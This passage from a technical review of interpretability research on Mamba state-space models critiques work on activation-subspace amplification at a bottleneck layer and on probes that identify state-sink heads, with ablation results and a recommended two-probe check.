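In Mamba-2 370M, atoms did better than deletion at 88.1% of 2,500 positions, but the formula again did worse than a constant, and the word-writing edit had no effect in 3,600 trials. Young attributes this to Mamba-2's different gates and readout. That explanation is incomplete, because nothing in Mamba-2 overwrites an added matrix, so the decay and query terms should be more accurate there than in Gated DeltaNet. The error may instead come from the later layers or from the shape of the atoms. Young treats Mamba-2's write as diagonal, although the update is usually an outer product of a key and a value. Retraining with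 outer-product atoms would test whether the shape is the cause.

### Scaling activations to improve performance

Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, intervened on models to improve their performance. They looked for a bottleneck, a layer that lets too little information through, and amplified its activations. In Mamba-130M, this was layer 20 of 24. According to slides by Sunku Mohan and colleagues, the bottleneck lies at about 85% of the depth in all five Mamba sizes, from 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

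The researchers chose what to amplify by weighting each token's activations by its estimated influence on other tokens and adding them up. They kept 668 of the sum's 768 coordinates, the ones that varied most between texts and whose removal affected next-token accuracy. They call these activation subspaces. When running the model, they multiplied the more important subspaces by 5 and the rest by 2. They chose these factors using text from the Pile.

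Scores rose by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks, without tuning for each task. Mamba-130M went from 84% to 92% on a test of finding a fact in a long text. This is good evidence that the strength of the layer's activations limits performance, but weak evidence about which information the model uses, because multiplying 668 coordinates, or 87% of them, is close to scaling up the whole layer. A random set of the same size would share about 581 coordinates with the chosen set, so even a comparison with random sets could hardly show that the selection mattered.

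The same problem affects Sunku Mohan and colleagues' test of factual knowledge. Disrupting the selected subspaces raised Mamba's perplexity on all nine kinds of fact, by factors of 1.5 to 5.7, while a transformer's perplexity fell on seven of them after a comparable edit. They conclude that Mamba stores knowledge in relatively few overlapping subspaces, but they had selected 668 out of 768. The edits also appear to act on the residual stream, which has 768 numbers in Mamba-130M, rather than on the recurrent state, which has 24,576 in each layer.

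### When a probe finds only some of the heads that matter

Researchers also use probes to decide which parts of a model perform a given task. *Detection vs. Execution* (Jiang, 2026) examined this practice in Mamba-2, and its revised version, *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026), reached a different conclusion.

Both versions study the state sink, a tendency of the gate Δ to open wider at boundary tokens such as the start-of-text marker and line breaks. The probe selects heads whose average gate input is at least 0.5 higher at the start marker than at ordinary tokens, but doesn't reach that threshold at any other kind of boundary token. In Mamba-2 2.7B, about 5% of the heads meet both conditions.

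Jiang originally concluded that these few heads drive the output, while the probe misses a larger group (27–35% of all heads) that shows the same signal but affects the output much less. The revision weakens the evidence for this division. The larger group's responses to the start marker and to line breaks have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, but random sets of heads from similar depths reach 0.82 to 0.86.

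Jiang and Zhang found another set of heads that matters just as much. They ranked heads by how strongly their gates respond at the start marker and selected as many as the original probe had found. In the 2.7B model, the two sets share only 13 of 254 heads. Compared with silencing random heads, silencing the original set raised the loss on the eight tokens after the marker by 1.70 nats more, and silencing the new set raised it by 2.40 nats more. An increase of 1.70 nats means that the probability of the correct token falls to less than a fifth of its previous value on average.

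The shared heads don't explain the whole effect. In the 2.7B model, the original set's remaining heads still added 0.82 nats, while the new set's added nothing. In the 1.3B model it was the other way round, and the new set's remaining heads added 2.01 nats. The probe therefore found some of the heads that matter but missed others, and which ones it missed depended on the model.

The signal that the probe reads also had little to do with the effect. When Jiang and Zhang removed the part of Δ that depends on the token, leaving each gate at a learned default, the loss rose by at most 0.16 nats. Silencing the same heads' outputs raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats, depending on the model and the tokens scored. Gates can still matter, since copying them between runs greatly changed how well Mamba-2 retrieved a phone number. But in these heads, an unusual gate seems to mark an important head without making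 it important.

The probe's heads matter for much more than boundary tokens. One test required models to retrieve a fact from a 1,024-token text. A trial counted as a success if the model gave the correct answer a high enough probability, even if it did not write the answer. Silencing the probe's heads reduced Mamba-2 2.7B's successes from 30 out of 30 to none, while silencing an equal number of other heads with strong gate activity did not change the result. In Mamba-1 2.8B, where the units are single channels, silencing the probe's channels also removed every success, but so did silencing other strongly active channels.

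Jiang and Zhang recommend a check that takes two more ablation runs. After selecting a set of heads with one probe, the researcher selects a second set with a different kind of probe. One run silences the heads that only the first probe found, and the other silences the heads that only the second found. If either run damages the output more than silencing random heads does, the heads that both probes found are not the whole mechanism.
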